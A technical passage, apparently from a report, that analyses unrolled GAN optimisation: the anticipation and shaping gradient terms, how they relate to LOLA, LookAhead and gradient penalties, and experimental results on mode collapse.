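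Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, prove the same doubling for a least-squares problem. More generally, they find the error of the two-term gradient is close to the square of the error of the first term alone. This requires the inner problem to have a unique optimum and the derivative of the simulated training to converge too. Under those conditions, the shaping term largely makes up for the steps the simulation did not take.

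Simulating more steps and using only the anticipation term may therefore be just as good. Running the simulation and backpropagating through it typically takes two or three times as much computation as running it forwards alone, so Ablin and colleagues compare the two-term gradient with the anticipation term from a simulation two or three times as long. If the inner training converges at an exponential rate, the longer simulation is the better use of computing time. If convergence is slower, the two-term gradient can be better. With noisy gradients and a constant step size, it reaches an accuracy that the anticipation term alone never reaches. GAN discriminators train on noisy batches too, but the proofs assume a much simpler inner problem than training a neural network, so they do not establish which method is better for GANs.

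The shaping term doesn't always vanish. In the game f = xy without the penalty, the discriminator has no optimum unless x is zero, and the shaping term, Kηx, grows with K (own calculation). Ablin and colleagues show that the cancellation also fails when the generator's outer objective differs from the discriminator's inner one, as it does with the non-saturating loss.

A very large K can also remove the useful part of the gradient. If real and generated samples do not overlap, as with the parallel lines described earlier, the full-response objective under the zero-sum loss is flat for a discriminator of unlimited capacity. A partly trained discriminator can still give the generator a useful gradient.

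### Earlier uses of the technique

Differentiating through an optimiser is older than GANs. In *Reverse-Mode AD in a Functional Framework* (2008), Pearlmutter and Siskind built a programming language with automatic differentiation (AD), which computes derivatives of functions written as programs. A program in this language could differentiate a function that itself computed derivatives, such as one that ran gradient descent.

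One of their examples was a zero-sum game in which the first player chooses s and t, the second chooses u and v, and the first player's loss is s² + t² − u² − v². An inner routine searches for the second player's best reply, and an outer routine differentiates through this search to minimise the first player's loss. The program finds the solution, with all four numbers at zero, which shows that the calculation works. But the second player's best reply is u = v = 0 whatever the first player does, so the first player has no influence to exploit and the shaping term is zero throughout.

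According to Metz and colleagues, *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) was the first work to scale the technique to deep networks. It used derivatives to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network trains. The method trains a network, measures its loss, and backpropagates through the entire training run to find how each setting affected that loss. In one experiment, it tuned 800 learning rates for a network that trained for 100 steps. The paper credits earlier proposals and small-scale applications, including work by Bengio in 2000 and Domke in 2012.

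Another of its experiments comes closer to a GAN. Maclaurin and colleagues treated the pixels of ten training images, one per digit, as settings to optimise. Starting from blank images, they adjusted the pixels so that a network trained on them would perform well on 10,000 other handwritten digits. An unrolled generator's gradient also measures how changes to training data affect the network that learns from it. But the adjustments in the digit experiment were meant to improve the network, whereas the generator's loss in a zero-sum GAN falls when the discriminator does worse.

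### What unrolling costs

The computing cost of each training step grows linearly with K. Every simulated update contains a gradient of f, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. In full, the effect of the generator on the copy builds up as

dθ_D^(k+1)/dθ_G = (I + η ∂²f/∂θ_D²) dθ_D^(k)/dθ_G + η ∂²f/∂θ_D∂θ_G

where I is the identity matrix and the second derivatives are those at θ_D^(k). The first part carries forward the effect of earlier simulated steps, and the second adds the effect of the generator's samples on the current step. The sequence starts from zero because the copy's initial parameters count as constants. The generator gets no credit for its past influence on the discriminator, only for its influence within the simulation.

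If each network had a million parameters, the matrix dθ_D^(K)/dθ_G would have a trillion entries. Backpropagation avoids building it by starting with the vector ∂f/∂θ_D^(K) and working backwards through the simulated steps, computing only the product of this vector and the second derivatives at each step. Pearlmutter and Siskind note that such a product takes as long to compute as the original function, up to a constant factor. Maclaurin and colleagues' algorithm uses the same shortcut.

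The backward pass also needs the intermediate values from all K steps, so memory use grows with K. Ten copies of a million parameters take only 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter (own calculation), although the networks' activations add to this. Storage becomes a serious problem when the simulation covers a whole training run. Maclaurin and colleagues consider a gigabyte of parameters that change tens of thousands of times, and storing every version would take tens of terabytes. Checkpointing reduces this by storing the parameters at only some steps and recomputing the rest when needed. Maclaurin and colleagues instead run gradient descent with momentum backwards, storing only the information that would otherwise be lost to rounding. With a momentum setting of 0.9, this cuts memory use by a factor of 200.

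Long simulations can also produce poor gradients. When Maclaurin and colleagues differentiated through 50 training steps of a small network, high learning rates made the gradient too erratic to indicate how the loss would change over a moderate distance. They partly avoided the problem by starting with small learning rates and stopping when the gradient began to grow.

### What the simulation needs to know

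A standard generator update needs only the slope of the discriminator's score at each generated sample. Unrolling has to reproduce the discriminator's training, so it needs the discriminator's current parameters, loss, training data and optimiser. These are all available in a GAN because both networks usually run in the same program.

Real examples never enter a standard generator's gradient, but they enter the gradient of f_K because the generator affects the simulated discriminator that scores them.

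The optimiser matters because the simulation must predict the steps the discriminator would take. The formulas above use plain gradient steps, but Metz and colleagues unrolled Adam in their experiments. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each step. An accurate simulation must start from the discriminator's current averages as well as its parameters, and the derivative must pass through the averages too. Automatic differentiation software computes this derivative.

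The copy can train on the same batch for all K steps or draw a new one each time. Metz and colleagues tried both, found no significant difference, and used a fixed batch in their main experiments. With a fixed batch, a long simulation could overfit the copy to those examples. And if the real discriminator's next step uses a different batch, even a one-step simulation will not predict that step exactly.

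Finally, the program must keep the generated samples connected to θ_G throughout the simulation. Detaching them would set the shaping term to zero and leave only the anticipation term, although it is harmless before an ordinary discriminator step.

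## Anticipating an update and shaping it

If the generated samples are detached during the simulation, the generator anticipates the discriminator's update but does not shape it. One can therefore test whether any training rule shapes its co-learner by putting a stop-gradient around the predicted update and checking whether the rule's gradient changes.

### LookAhead and LOLA

Letcher and colleagues compare two update rules that differ only in this stop-gradient. Player 1 has parameters θ¹ and minimises a loss L¹, while player 2 has θ² and L². Player 1 expects player 2 to take one naive step of size α:

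Δθ² = −α ∇₂L²

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for derivatives with respect to θ¹ and θ². In a zero-sum GAN with the generator as player 1, L¹ is f and L² is −f, so Δθ² is the ordinary discriminator step. Player 1 then minimises one of two objectives:

LookAhead: L¹(θ¹, θ² + ⊥Δθ²)

LOLA: L¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

LOLA is short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, the method of Foerster and colleagues. For small α, the gradients are

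naive: ∇₁L¹

LookAhead: ∇₁L¹ + (∇₂₁L¹)ᵀ Δθ²

LOLA: ∇₁L¹ + (∇₂₁L¹)ᵀ Δθ² + (∇₁Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂L¹

where ∇₂₁L¹ contains the mixed second derivatives of L¹. The term that LookAhead adds corrects player 1's gradient for the move that player 2 is about to make, and LOLA's last term is the shaping term.

Letcher and colleagues also write the rules for all players at once by stacking each player's gradient of its own loss into a vector ξ. Naive learning then follows ξ, LookAhead follows (I − αH_o)ξ, and LOLA follows (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ. The matrix H_o describes how each player's gradient changes with the other players' parameters, and χ collects the shaping terms. In LookAhead and LOLA, every player anticipates the others' updates, whereas unrolled optimization with K = 1 gives the generator the LOLA objective but leaves the discriminator naive.

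The name LOLA refers to more than one update rule. Foerster and colleagues originally kept the naive gradient and the shaping term but dropped the anticipation correction to focus on influencing the other learner. Letcher and colleagues restored the correction because they needed it for stability. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* also includes both terms, and labels them "anticipate" and "shape".

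LOLA's objective assumes that player 2's step responds to player 1's new parameters. Letcher and colleagues point out that this is inaccurate when both players move at once, because player 2 computes its step from player 1's old parameters and reacts to the new ones only a step later. The assumption is more accurate for a GAN with alternating updates. If the discriminator moves right after the generator, with a plain gradient step on the same batch used in the simulation, f_1 is exactly the generator's loss after that step.

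### Zhang and Lesser's policy prediction

Researchers disagree about which rule came first. Metz and colleagues credit Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, with differentiating through a single step of gradient ascent in simple matrix games. Foerster and colleagues say that the 2010 method only learns a best response to the predicted parameters, and Letcher and colleagues identify it with LookAhead.

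The equations settle the question. Zhang and Lesser study repeated games between a row player and a column player with two actions each. Let a be the probability that the row player chooses its first action and b the same probability for the column player. Their expected payoffs are V_r and V_c, which they try to maximise. The row player predicts that b will move by γ ∂V_c/∂b, where γ is the prediction length, and evaluates its own partial derivative ∂V_r/∂a at the predicted value. Written out, its gradient is

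∂V_r/∂a + γ u_r ∂V_c/∂b

where u_r is the rate at which the row player's gradient changes with b. Differentiating through the prediction would add γ u_c ∂V_r/∂b, where u_c is the rate at which the column player's gradient changes with a. This term does not appear anywhere in the 2010 update. The method is therefore LookAhead, and Metz and colleagues describe it wrongly.

Suppose the game also gave the row player an extra point whenever the column player chooses its first action, whatever the row player does. The row player could earn more of these points only by influencing what the column player learns. This bonus changes a shaping learner's gradient by γu_c but leaves Zhang and Lesser's gradient unchanged (own calculation).

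The misdescription matters little for zero-sum games. Since u_c = −u_r and V_c = −V_r, the missing term equals the correction already present, γ u_r ∂V_c/∂b. Differentiating through a prediction of length γ therefore gives the same gradient as predicting 2γ ahead without differentiating (own calculation), so results about one rule apply to the other with an adjusted prediction length.

The main result of the 2010 paper is that policy prediction makes the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Earlier work had shown that when both players follow ordinary gradients with infinitely small steps, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, but their strategies may keep cycling. Zhang and Lesser prove that the strategies converge when both players predict, and they state the same result for the case where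 only one does, as in an unrolled GAN. The theorems cover only games with two players and two actions each. They also require γ to be small enough, because a player that predicts too far ahead can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues later proved that when all players use LookAhead with small enough steps, they converge to nearby stable fixed points in any game with sufficiently smooth losses, under a technical condition on the second derivatives.

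### Why the two effects are equal in a zero-sum GAN

The equality found in matrix games holds approximately for any GAN trained with the zero-sum loss. Let g be the discriminator's gradient, ∂f/∂θ_D. If the simulated steps are small and few, g hardly changes along the way, and the copy moves by about Kηg. A first-order expansion of f around the current θ_D then gives

f_K ≈ f + Kη‖g‖²

The unrolled generator therefore minimises its usual loss plus a penalty on the size of the discriminator's gradient. To see what each term of the gradient contributes, let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²f/∂θ_G∂θ_D. To first order,

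anticipation term ≈ ∂f/∂θ_G + KηMg

shaping term ≈ KηMg

The anticipation term is the naive gradient plus a correction, and the shaping term equals that correction. Together, the correction and the shaping term add 2KηMg, the gradient of the penalty, to the naive gradient (own calculation).

This equality follows from two facts. First, anticipation depends on how the generator's gradient changes when the discriminator moves, and shaping depends on how the discriminator's gradient changes when the generator moves. Both are mixed derivatives of the same function f, so they are the same numbers. Second, both terms multiply these derivatives by g. In the anticipation correction, g gives the discriminator's step, and in the shaping term, it measures how strongly the generator's loss depends on the discriminator. The same g fills both roles because the discriminator is trained to increase the function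 that the generator is trained to decrease.

Shaping therefore strengthens the correction without changing its direction. To first order, a generator that accounts for its influence on the discriminator behaves like one that ignores this influence but predicts twice as far ahead. The original LOLA rule, which keeps only the shaping correction, coincides with LookAhead.

A small discriminator step raises f by about η‖g‖², so ‖g‖² measures how much the discriminator can gain from its next step. The penalty therefore pushes the unrolled generator toward samples that leave the discriminator little to gain. Metz and colleagues similarly describe the generator as looking for steps that the discriminator will have a hard time responding to.

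In the earlier example with two data points, where the discriminator rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, ‖g‖² is 0.2225 when all generated samples are on A and 0.01 when they are evenly split, so the penalty for collapse is about 22 times as large. With η = 0.1, the approximation predicts that the even split becomes better at K = 6, while in the full simulation this took seven steps (own calculation).

The gradient can also be small when the samples are bad, because a discriminator that already classifies nearly everything correctly with high confidence has little room to improve. The penalty and its slope are then both close to zero, so a generator that produces obviously bad samples gets about as little guidance as before.

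At every fixed point g is zero, so the simulated copy does not move and the shaping term is zero for any K. Conversely, at any fixed point of unrolled training the discriminator's own update must be zero, so g = 0 and the generator's unrolled gradient equals the naive one. Unrolling therefore leaves the fixed points of a zero-sum GAN unchanged (own calculation) and can only affect whether and how fast the generator and discriminator reach them.

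These results depend on the two losses being exact opposites. In other games, player 1's loss may still depend on θ² at a point where player 2 has no reason to move. The shaping term can then push the players away from a fixed point, so Letcher and colleagues developed an algorithm that scales the term down when necessary. Shaping can also do more in these games than a longer prediction can. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, LOLA learners mostly cooperate, while LookAhead learners mostly defect.

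### What happens beyond the first order

In longer simulations, g changes noticeably and the two corrections increasingly differ, as they did in the earlier game f = xy − y²/2.

Adding the shaping term is still equivalent to predicting twice as far when f is quadratic and the discriminator takes plain gradient steps. The shaping term after K simulated steps then equals exactly what another K steps would add to the anticipation term, so both terms at K give the same gradient as anticipation alone at 2K (own calculation). The doubling in that game is one example, and Ablin and colleagues' least-squares result has the same structure.

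This also shows how the direction can begin to differ. A discriminator whose training is converging learns some things within the first K steps and others more slowly. The shaping term stands in for steps K + 1 to 2K, so it gives relatively more weight to what the discriminator learns slowly. But an anticipating generator with a longer simulation would receive the same information.

Real discriminators are not quadratic functions of their parameters, and Adam does not take plain gradient steps, so the exact doubling is only a guide to how a real GAN will behave. It is likely to be more accurate for short simulations, over which f is closer to quadratic.

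### The penalty without the simulation

If the main effect of unrolling is a penalty on ‖g‖², the generator could use the penalty directly. Nagarajan and Kolter proposed this in 2017, after their analysis of when GANs are stable. Their generator minimises

f + λ‖∂f/∂θ_D‖²

and their discriminator trains as usual. (They write η for the weight λ.) They note that the method is closely related to unrolling with one step, and that it gives the generator a similar kind of foresight. In the first-order approximation, λ corresponds to Kη. The program still has to differentiate a gradient, but it needs no copy of the discriminator and no chain of simulated updates, and the weight can take any value without extra computation.

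The penalty supplies the damping that the generator lacked. In the one-parameter model of motion near a fixed point, where the generator followed dx/dt = −py and the discriminator dy/dt = px − qy, the generator's equation becomes

dx/dt = −p(1 − 2λq)y − 2λp²x

The last term pulls the generator back towards the fixed point (own calculation, following their analysis). This matters most for the Wasserstein GAN, where q is zero. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that with the penalty a Wasserstein GAN converges from nearby starting points for any positive λ, under conditions like those of their original theorem. For the original GAN, their proof requires λ to be below a limit, which is 1/(2q) in the one-parameter model. That model is stable for every positive λ, so the limit may reflect the method of proof more than a real risk of instability (own calculation). Both theorems assume infinitely small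 steps.

Nagarajan and Kolter also compared their penalty with ten-step unrolling on the eight clusters of points that Metz and colleagues had used. With λ = 0.5, the generated samples spread out quickly, whereas the unrolled generator first explored a few clusters and then gradually redistributed its samples. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that their method can be as powerful as ten-step unrolling, which is slower.

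However, the two methods applied the correction at different strengths. The unrolled GAN had a step size of 0.0001, so with plain gradient steps its Kη would be 0.001, one five-hundredth of λ (own calculation). The actual gap may be much smaller, because the published unrolling method uses Adam, whose steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient. Still, the faster spreading could come from a stronger correction rather than a better kind of correction.

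### The circling game with unrolling

The game f = xy shows how much the strength of the correction matters. The discriminator's gradient is x, and K simulated steps take y to y + Kηx. Because f has no curvature in y, the first-order formula is exact:

f_K = xy + Kηx²

The generator's naive gradient is y. Anticipating the discriminator's update adds Kηx, and shaping that update adds another Kηx. The following table shows the factor by which the pair's distance from the fixed point changes over 100 steps at η = 0.1 when both players update simultaneously, ignoring the slight variation within each cycle around the fixed point (own calculation).

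| Simulated steps K | Anticipation alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.009 |

Anticipation alone at K = 10 also gives 0.009, as expected from the doubling rule. The figures come from writing the generator's gradient as y + cηx, where c is K for anticipation alone and 2K for both terms. Each step then multiplies the distance by √(1 + (1 − c)η²) on average. This formula holds as long as the pair still spirals, which at η = 0.1 means c below 20.

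With one step of anticipation, the generator responds to y + ηx, the value that the discriminator reaches in the same round. The updates are therefore identical to those of alternating training with the discriminator moving first, and the pair stays on an ellipse for the same reason as before.

The modified losses of Rosca and colleagues explain why one step of anticipation, averaged over a full turn, only cancels the pair's outward movement. Their interaction terms push the pair outwards by rewarding each network when the other's gradient is larger, and unrolling penalises the generator for the same quantity. Adding the shaping term doubles this penalty, so the pair moves inwards about as fast as naive learners move outwards (own calculation).

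This seems to contradict Zhang and Lesser's theorem that one predicting player is enough for convergence. But the theorem keeps the prediction length γ fixed while the actual steps become infinitely small, so the player effectively predicts many steps ahead. For finite simultaneous steps in f = xy, a single anticipating player brings the pair inwards only if γ is greater than the step size η (own calculation). *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* also allows its learners to assume a larger step size than the other player uses, which amounts to looking several steps ahead.

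Simulating too far ahead slows convergence and eventually prevents it. The pair approaches the fixed point fastest at about K = 10 with both terms, or K = 20 with anticipation alone. With longer simulations, the generator keeps x so close to zero that the discriminator, whose gradient is x, hardly moves. At K = 50 with both terms, the pair soon covers only about 1% of the remaining distance per step. Above K = 100, the generator's steps overshoot so far that the pair diverges (own calculation).

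### Removing the shaping term from a GAN

Metz and colleagues tested the two terms separately on the eight clusters. They used the zero-sum loss, so the derivation above should apply at least roughly. They placed a stop-gradient between the simulated steps, which removes the shaping term and keeps the anticipation term, and compared this version with full unrolling at different values of K.

In the first test, training became stable at three simulated steps with or without the shaping term. Metz and colleagues suspected that the problem was so simple that the discriminator nearly reached its optimum for every generator step, and the shaping term vanishes at that optimum. To check this, they let the generator take five steps for each discriminator step, so that the discriminator lagged behind. Training then needed five simulated steps to converge with the shaping term and ten without it.

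The result is weak support for the doubling rule, even though the ratio is exactly what the rule predicts and the test changed only the term in question. It comes from one toy dataset with small networks, and Metz and colleagues also used 5 and 10 in most of their other experiments, so the real thresholds may lie below them. The simulated discriminator used Adam, to which the derivation does not strictly apply. The first comparison also fits the rule less well. If three steps of anticipation are enough, the rule implies that two steps with both terms should be too, but Metz and colleagues report that both versions needed three.

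The experiment also does not separate the effect of the correction's strength from that of its direction. Anticipation alone succeeded once the simulation was long enough, which suggests the shaping term was useful but not essential. A better test would compare both terms at K unrolled steps with anticipation alone at 2K steps throughout training and check whether the generators follow similar paths.

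A later experiment by Letcher and colleagues leaves the same question open. It trained GANs on another mixture of clusters, with both networks looking ahead. Naive training collapsed and hopped between clusters. LOLA spread its samples over all the clusters within 8,000 iterations. LookAhead collapsed and hopped at first, began to add clusters near the end of that period, and covered them all only much later. If the losses were exact opposites, a weaker correction in the same direction as LOLA's would produce this kind of delay. In their algorithm, a single α sets both the size of the real steps and the length of the prediction, so LookAhead could not predict further ahead without also taking larger steps.

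LOLA also often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations. Letcher and colleagues suggest that this may be because its updates are still aimed at exploiting the other network's learning. In an exactly zero-sum game, the shaping term is zero at the fixed point, so it could not cause such a drift by moving that point. It could still cause one by making the correction too strong for the step size, as very long simulations do in f = xy.

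## What tests of unrolling found, and what replaced it

Metz and colleagues tested unrolling on five datasets, from points in a plane to photographs. Unrolling helped most where ordinary training failed completely. On larger image models, which already trained reasonably well, the benefit was smaller and harder to measure.

### Where ordinary training fails completely

The test of the two gradient terms used eight clusters evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. Each is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighbouring centres are about 77 standard deviations apart (own calculation). To cover all eight, the generator must divide its samples among clusters with almost no data between them.

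Without unrolling, the generator put nearly all its samples on one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring. With ten simulated steps, it quickly spread its samples over all eight clusters and kept them there.

Metz and colleagues also tried training the generator against several recent versions of the discriminator at once, but this did not visibly improve stability. When they kept five versions and replaced them less often, training became less stable the older the versions were. They suggest that an old discriminator is accurate only in the regions where it trained and no longer learns, so the generator can exploit its errors elsewhere, and newer discriminators then overcorrect. This is evidence against keeping old discriminators, but not necessarily against showing old samples to the current one, because it is still learning and can correct its mistakes.

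The second dataset was handwritten digits, and the two networks were deliberately mismatched. The generator was a recurrent network that drew each image one column at a time over 28 steps, while the discriminator was a convolutional network that saw the whole image. According to Metz and colleagues, all earlier successful GANs had used more symmetrical pairs. Under ordinary training, the generator collapsed and cycled through a series of digit-like blobs. With 20 simulated steps, it appeared to produce the full range of digits, although the only evidence is the sample images.

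### Counting modes on stacked digits

To test unrolling numerically, Metz and colleagues made images with a random digit in each of the red, green and blue channels. This gives 1,000 equally common combinations, each counted as a mode. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, identified the digits with a separate classifier, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

This count can overstate coverage, because a single sample is enough to cover a mode and a classifier error can add one that the generator never produced. They therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the generated combinations from an even spread. It is zero if all 1,000 combinations are equally common and log 1,000, about 6.9, if only one appears. The effective number in the table is this report's own calculation, 1,000 · exp(−KL), and gives the number of equally common modes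 that would have the same divergence. The ranges are standard errors.

| Simulated steps K | Modes found, quarter-size discriminator | Effective number | Modes found, half-size discriminator | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 ± 20.7 | 2.5 | 628.0 ± 140.9 | 76 |
| 1 | 65.4 ± 34.8 | 2.7 | 523.6 ± 55.8 | 87 |
| 5 | 236.4 ± 63.3 | 9.4 | 732.0 ± 45.0 | 190 |
| 10 | 327.2 ± 74.7 | 9.5 | 817.4 ± 37.9 | 239 |

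Ten simulated steps raised the number of modes found in both cases. The gain with the quarter-size discriminator is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With the half-size discriminator, the gain is only 1.3 times its standard error, mainly because results without unrolling varied widely between runs (own calculation). The effective numbers of modes are much lower throughout. Even the generator that found 327 modes produced them so unevenly that its output was only as varied as that of a generator producing fewer than ten modes equally often.

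With the half-size discriminator, the generator produced fewer modes after one simulated step than after none. But this difference is well within the error, and the effective number of modes rose slightly, so the result is only weak evidence that a single step does harm.

A larger discriminator helped more than unrolling did. Moving from the quarter-size to the half-size discriminator without unrolling raised the count from 30.6 to 628.0, while ten unrolling steps with the quarter-size one raised it only to 327.2. Metz and colleagues think that unrolling in effect gives the discriminator more capacity, because the simulated copy can adapt to whatever the generator is doing wrong. That would explain why the smaller discriminator benefited more from unrolling.

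The quarter-size discriminator's three convolutional layers had 2, 4 and 8 channels, compared with 64, 128 and 256 in the model for photographs. Metz and colleagues used such small networks because models of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling. The experiment therefore shows that unrolling can partly compensate for a weak discriminator, but not that normal-sized GANs needed it on this dataset.

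### Colours and photographs

A generator can produce every digit and still lack variety within each. To test for this, Metz and colleagues gave each handwritten digit a single colour drawn from a continuous distribution. They then compared the colours of generated and real digits using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better.

With one simulated step, the match was worse than with ordinary training at all three network sizes. The divergence rose from 0.073 to 0.142 with the smallest networks, from 0.095 to 0.119 with the middle size, and from 0.034 to 0.050 with the largest. Five steps gave a closer match than ordinary training at every size, with divergences of 0.049, 0.055 and 0.027. Ten steps gave 0.075, 0.074 and 0.025, so the smallest networks did no better than without unrolling.

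Metz and colleagues suspect that unrolling by one step introduces oscillations. The circling game f = xy gives no reason to expect this, since one unrolling step with both gradient terms pulled x and y inwards. But that calculation assumed the zero-sum loss, whereas the paper's appendix gives the photograph models a generator loss of the non-saturating form, although with its sign reversed. The largest coloured-digit networks share those models' architecture.

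For the final dataset, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Metz and colleagues trained a standard convolutional GAN five times each with 0, 1, 5 and 10 simulated steps. The samples showed no obvious difference in visual quality, so they tested how closely each generator could reproduce 1,280 training images. For each image, they searched for the noise vector whose output came closest and measured the average squared pixel error.

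| Simulated steps K | Average error | Share of images reproduced best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0231 | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0.0195 | 22.97% |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 15.31% |
| 10 | 0.0181 | 61.09% |

Ten steps reduced the error by 22%, and a single step provided nearly three quarters of that reduction (own calculation). The standard generator gave the best reproduction for only 8 of the 1,280 images. The search tests what a generator can produce but not how often it does so, because random sampling may rarely draw the best noise vector. A second test partly addressed this by comparing randomly chosen pairs of images. Pairs from the standard GAN were more alike than pairs of real photographs, and with more unrolling the distances between samples came closer to those in the data.

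Metz and colleagues say that none of their measures is conclusive alone but find them very convincing together. The measures support the claim that unrolling increased variety in these models, but they don't show that it was the best use of computation, since the networks apparently trained for the same number of updates whatever the value of K, and each unrolled update takes more computation. Metz and colleagues also mention early positive results from a less computationally demanding method, which calculates how one simulated step changes the gradient and then pushes the gradient further in the same direction. These results fit the first-order analysis, in which simulating more steps mainly strengthens the same correction.

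### When the simulated discriminator goes the wrong way

*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) tested how closely unrolling matches training against an optimal discriminator, using a GAN simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Their real data come from an even mixture of two Gaussians on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. The generator is a mixture of the same form, and training adjusts only its two means. The discriminator outputs 1 inside two intervals and 0 elsewhere, and training moves the ends of the intervals. The objective is

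L = E_x[D(x)] + E_z[1 − D(G(z))]

without the logarithms of the original GAN. Two intervals are enough for an optimal discriminator, because the difference between two such mixtures changes sign at most three times. Against this discriminator, L equals 1 plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of values.

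In the main experiment, Li and colleagues compared ordinary simultaneous training, unrolling with five simulated steps, and training the generator against the optimal discriminator at every step. The real means were −0.5 and 0.5. The generator's starting means came from a grid running from −1 to 1 for each mean, with 120 random pairs of starting intervals tried at every grid point. Each run lasted 3,000 iterations with a step size of 0.3 and succeeded if the total variation distance ended below 0.1.

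All three methods failed when the generator's two means started at the same value, because the means then receive identical gradients and can never separate. Training with the optimal discriminator succeeded from every other starting point on the grid. Unrolling succeeded more often than ordinary training but failed in many runs.

Li and colleagues also prove that training with an optimal discriminator converges from essentially any start, whereas the local stability theorems discussed earlier require the pair to start near the solution. The proof requires small enough generator steps and a limit on how far out the means lie. The real means must also be some distance apart from each other, and so must the generator's means at the start of training.

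Many of the failures came from what the paper calls discriminator collapse. If one of the discriminator's intervals lies entirely where generated samples are denser than real data, it lowers the discriminator's objective, so each gradient step moves the interval's two ends closer together. Eventually the interval closes and no longer contributes to the generator's gradient. According to Li and colleagues, it never reopens.

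In one of their examples, the real means are −2 and 2, the generator's means are −1 and 2.5, and the left interval runs from −1 to 0.2. Generated samples are denser than real data throughout this interval. Real data are denser to the left of about −1.5, half a unit beyond the interval's edge, but to reach that region, the interval would first have to widen over points that make the objective worse. Gradient steps therefore shrink it. With the generator fixed and a step size of 0.3, the interval's width falls from 1.2 to about 0.99 after five steps, and the interval closes on the 24th step (own calculation).

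A simulated copy of the discriminator takes the same steps, so a longer simulation brings its interval closer to closing and gives the generator less information from that interval. The shaping term does push the generator somewhat to reduce the mismatch at the interval's ends, which may help explain why unrolling succeeded more often. But the simulation does not reach the optimal discriminator's response if the discriminator's gradient steps do not lead there. Li and colleagues also saw both intervals close in unrolled training. Once they close, L equals 1 whatever the generator does, so the generator's gradient is zero for any K.

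As K grows, unrolling approaches a local optimum of the discriminator, but the convergence proof needs the global one. Neural networks have far more parameters than the four interval ends here, and so more ways to change, and Li and colleagues leave open how often they get stuck at similar local optima. Their results favour the optimal discriminator partly because Gaussians overlap everywhere, unlike the parallel lines described earlier.

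### Later comparisons on stacked digits

Two later papers that proposed competing methods reported much worse results for unrolling. *VEEGAN* (2017) adds a network that maps images back to noise vectors. On stacked digits, it reports 48.7 modes and a KL divergence of 4.32 for an unrolled GAN, against 150 modes and a divergence of 2.95 for its own method. The divergences correspond to about 13 and 52 equally common modes (own calculation). On CIFAR-10, its method also had roughly half the unrolled GAN's reconstruction error, 0.0068 against 0.013.

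*PacGAN* (2017) repeats the figure of 48.7 and reports that its method found all 1,000 modes in every trial. It also notes that unrolled GANs can find up to 82% of the modes with ten simulated steps, which matches the 817.4 modes in the original experiments.

Too few simulated steps cannot explain the whole gap between 48.7 and 817.4 modes. Even without unrolling, the GAN with the half-size discriminator in the original experiments produced 628 modes. *VEEGAN* used the same generator for every method and a standard convolutional discriminator for the unrolled GAN, so the difference probably lies in the networks and their settings. Its comparison shows that unrolling did not prevent mode collapse in that design, but it is weak evidence about the method in general. *PacGAN* cautions that other kinds of GAN might learn most or all of the modes if properly tuned.

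Other results on this dataset vary just as widely. A 2025 comparison lists 99 modes for a plain convolutional GAN next to the same score of 150 for *VEEGAN*. If both figures come from the same experiment, the unrolled GAN did worse there than the plain one. Metz and colleagues found that plain convolutional GANs of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes, so a mode count means little without details of the networks that produced it.

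*PacGAN* proposes packing, the more interesting alternative because it addresses a cause of collapse directly. The discriminator judges several samples together, all real or all generated, rather than one at a time. Two nearly identical images in the same pack are then a sign that both are generated. Once the discriminator has learned this, repetition immediately lowers the generator's score, and even a naive generator's gradient reflects it. The generator therefore gets from the discriminator's current score some of the information it would otherwise get only by anticipating the discriminator's training.

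### Getting the same correction in other ways

Besides LOLA and LookAhead, Letcher and colleagues tested consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment on a GAN. Consensus optimisation adds a penalty on the size of both gradients to each network's loss, and symplectic gradient adjustment corrects the gradients for the game's tendency to rotate. Both methods spread their samples over all the clusters within 8,000 iterations, as LOLA did. Stable Opponent Shaping, which Letcher and colleagues developed to scale down the shaping term when necessary, did the same and, unlike LOLA, stayed at the solution in longer runs.

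Letcher and colleagues estimated the KL divergence of each generator's distribution from the true one using 25,600 samples. Consensus optimisation and Stable Opponent Shaping did slightly better by the end, and LOLA was faster at first, but Letcher and colleagues caution that these small differences may come from random sampling. Each method used the learning rate that worked best for it at iteration 8,000, so the comparison favours methods that do well by then.

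The success of symplectic gradient adjustment helps explain why LookAhead was slow in the earlier comparison with LOLA. In an exactly zero-sum game, symplectic gradient adjustment corrects the generator's gradient by a multiple of Mg, where g is the discriminator's gradient and M contains the mixed second derivatives of f. LookAhead's correction points in the same direction, but its weight is tied to the learning rate, while symplectic gradient adjustment can set the weight separately (own calculation). If the test used the zero-sum loss, LookAhead was probably slow because its correction was too weak, not because it lacked a shaping term.

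The gradient penalty of Nagarajan and Kolter provides this correction too. They also tested it on stacked digits, where a standard convolutional GAN produced more varied images with the penalty than without it. But they showed only sample images, and did not count modes or compare the results with an unrolled GAN.

Consensus optimisation also penalises the generator for the size of g, so all of these methods are at least partly related to unrolling. They produce its main first-order effect without simulating the discriminator's updates.

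### Flattening the discriminator

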